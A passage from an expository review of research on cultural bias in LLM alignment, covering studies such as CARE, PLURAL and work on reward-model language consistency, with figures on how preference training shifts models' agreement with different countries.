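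The results in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) fit this account. The paper compares the answers of people in seven countries to 245 survey questions with models' answers before and after fine-tuning and preference training. Before this training, Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians. In the finished chat model, the difference was 4.5 points. The original model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat model agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The balance between Americans and Germans or Australians didn't change significantly. Two other models, both trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, followed a similar pattern. The shift is modest, and the preference pairs may account for only part of it because the comparison also covers supervised fine-tuning.

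Ryan and colleagues also found that a language model does not always inherit the biases of the reward model used to train it. They used the Starling reward model to score statements about 181 countries, such as statements about which has the best flag. For the countries included in a 2017 Gallup survey of Americans, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking. Yet the language model trained with this reward model ranked countries much as other models derived from the same base model did, probably because the training prompts seldom raised such questions. A reward model's bias on a topic such as tipping will affect a language model only if the training prompts lead to answers about that topic.

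Languages other than English can also be a source of bias. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models score the same cultural content inconsistently when the prompt language changes. The Skywork model that labelled CroCo's pairs was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two others tended to be more consistent with English ones. The paper suggests that each reward model is most consistent in the main language of its base model's pretraining data.

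Methods that treat English answers as the standard have done little to improve answers to cultural questions. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues compared several of these methods on CARE, a set of cultural questions with native speakers' preferences. Treating translated English answers as the preferred ones lowered the scores of all three small models by 0.6 to 2.1 points. MPO, a method designed for safety, changed them by less than a point. In one of the team's examples, a model's English and Chinese answers repeated a common misconception about Greek etiquette, while its Arabic answer was correct.

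### Training on native speakers' preferences

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested the effect of using labels from people who know the culture. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rated answers to questions about subjects such as food, proverbs and social norms, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a preference pair. Nine language models wrote the answers, so the native speakers contributed mainly the questions and the ratings.

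The team trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scored their answers to 150 new questions per culture from 1 to 10, comparing each with a human reference, and its scores correlated closely with those of native speakers. The table shows the average score across the four models. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca are translated English preference datasets. In the MAPO column, the models trained on CARE's questions with labels from MAPO's automatic scoring instead of from people.

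| Language | Before | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, OpenOrca | MAPO, CARE questions | DPO, native labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.84 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.29 |
| Chinese | 5.27 | 5.35 | 5.11 | 5.58 | 5.75 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | – | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Native labels gave the highest average in every language, even though the Japanese OpenOrca set was about 17 times as large as CARE's. Supervised fine-tuning on CARE lowered the average in all three languages.

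The gains are small, though, and the labels explain only part of them. With the same questions and no human judgements, MAPO produced 92% of the gain in Arabic, 64% in Chinese and 40% in Japanese. Including questions about the culture seems to matter as much as who ranks the answers. The evidence is mixed, because MAPO slightly lowered CARE scores for two of the three smaller models in the later comparison by Guo, Wakaki and colleagues.

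Preference training also did little for weak models here. Mistral 7B, which began with the lowest scores, barely improved in Chinese or Japanese. Further pretraining and instruction tuning on Japanese text raised Llama 3.1 8B from 2.63 to 5.69 on the Japanese questions, and training on CARE's preferences then added 0.32. A developer with a limited budget would therefore start with more Japanese text before adding preference data.

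Labels from native speakers are expensive, but a few hundred may be enough to train a classifier that can label many more pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations using 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more for preference training. Its accuracy was 58% to 75% on three English datasets. At 62% accuracy, random errors would leave only about a quarter of the training signal, although the much larger number of pairs partly makes up for this. They propose the method for groups whose preferences AI judges don't capture, but their preference-training experiments used standard English data, so the benefit for such groups is plausible but not yet shown.

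### Adapted prompts and survey answers

Culturally adapted prompts are a cheaper way to address the problem. As described earlier, Mora and colleagues had a model rewrite translated prompts to suit each language's culture, and fine-tuning on the answers beat fine-tuning on plain translations. Adaptation addresses the choice of subjects, which the CARE results suggest is a large part of the problem. But it doesn't settle whose judgement decides the answers, because the same model adapted the prompts and answered them. A German prompt about Christmas therefore reflects that model's idea of Germany.

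*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws the judgements from people instead, without asking them to rate any answers. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has national samples from 92 countries. A language model reads one respondent's answers on a subject, such as the importance of family and work. It then writes a realistic dilemma, a chosen reply that fits the respondent's values and a rejected one that doesn't. The dataset has about 500,000 pairs, all in English to separate values from language.

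DPO on one country's preference pairs brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to that country's profile in a separate survey of managers. The average error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, while telling the model the user's country reduced it by 6.3% at most. In a blind test, Indian evaluators had an estimated 72% chance of judging the trained model's answer more typical of national values, and Japanese evaluators had a 71% chance. The estimate for Brazil was 58%, which could be due to chance. The test used the 36 prompts on which the models differed most, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary conversations.

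The country models also resembled one another far more than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between national profiles. SFT on the same data preserved 30%. Part of each country's improvement may therefore come from a shared shift away from the original model's defaults, rather than from learning what is specific to Japan or India.

A national average can also become a stereotype. Most Indians differ from the Indian average in some respect, and a model that treats them all as average will be wrong about many of its intended users. Some respondents think that men should have more right to a job than women, and Agarwal and colleagues deliberately keep such views in the data. Their models changed little on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. More preference data won't resolve conflicts between faithful national values and a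 single safety standard, so developers who want both will have to decide which takes priority.
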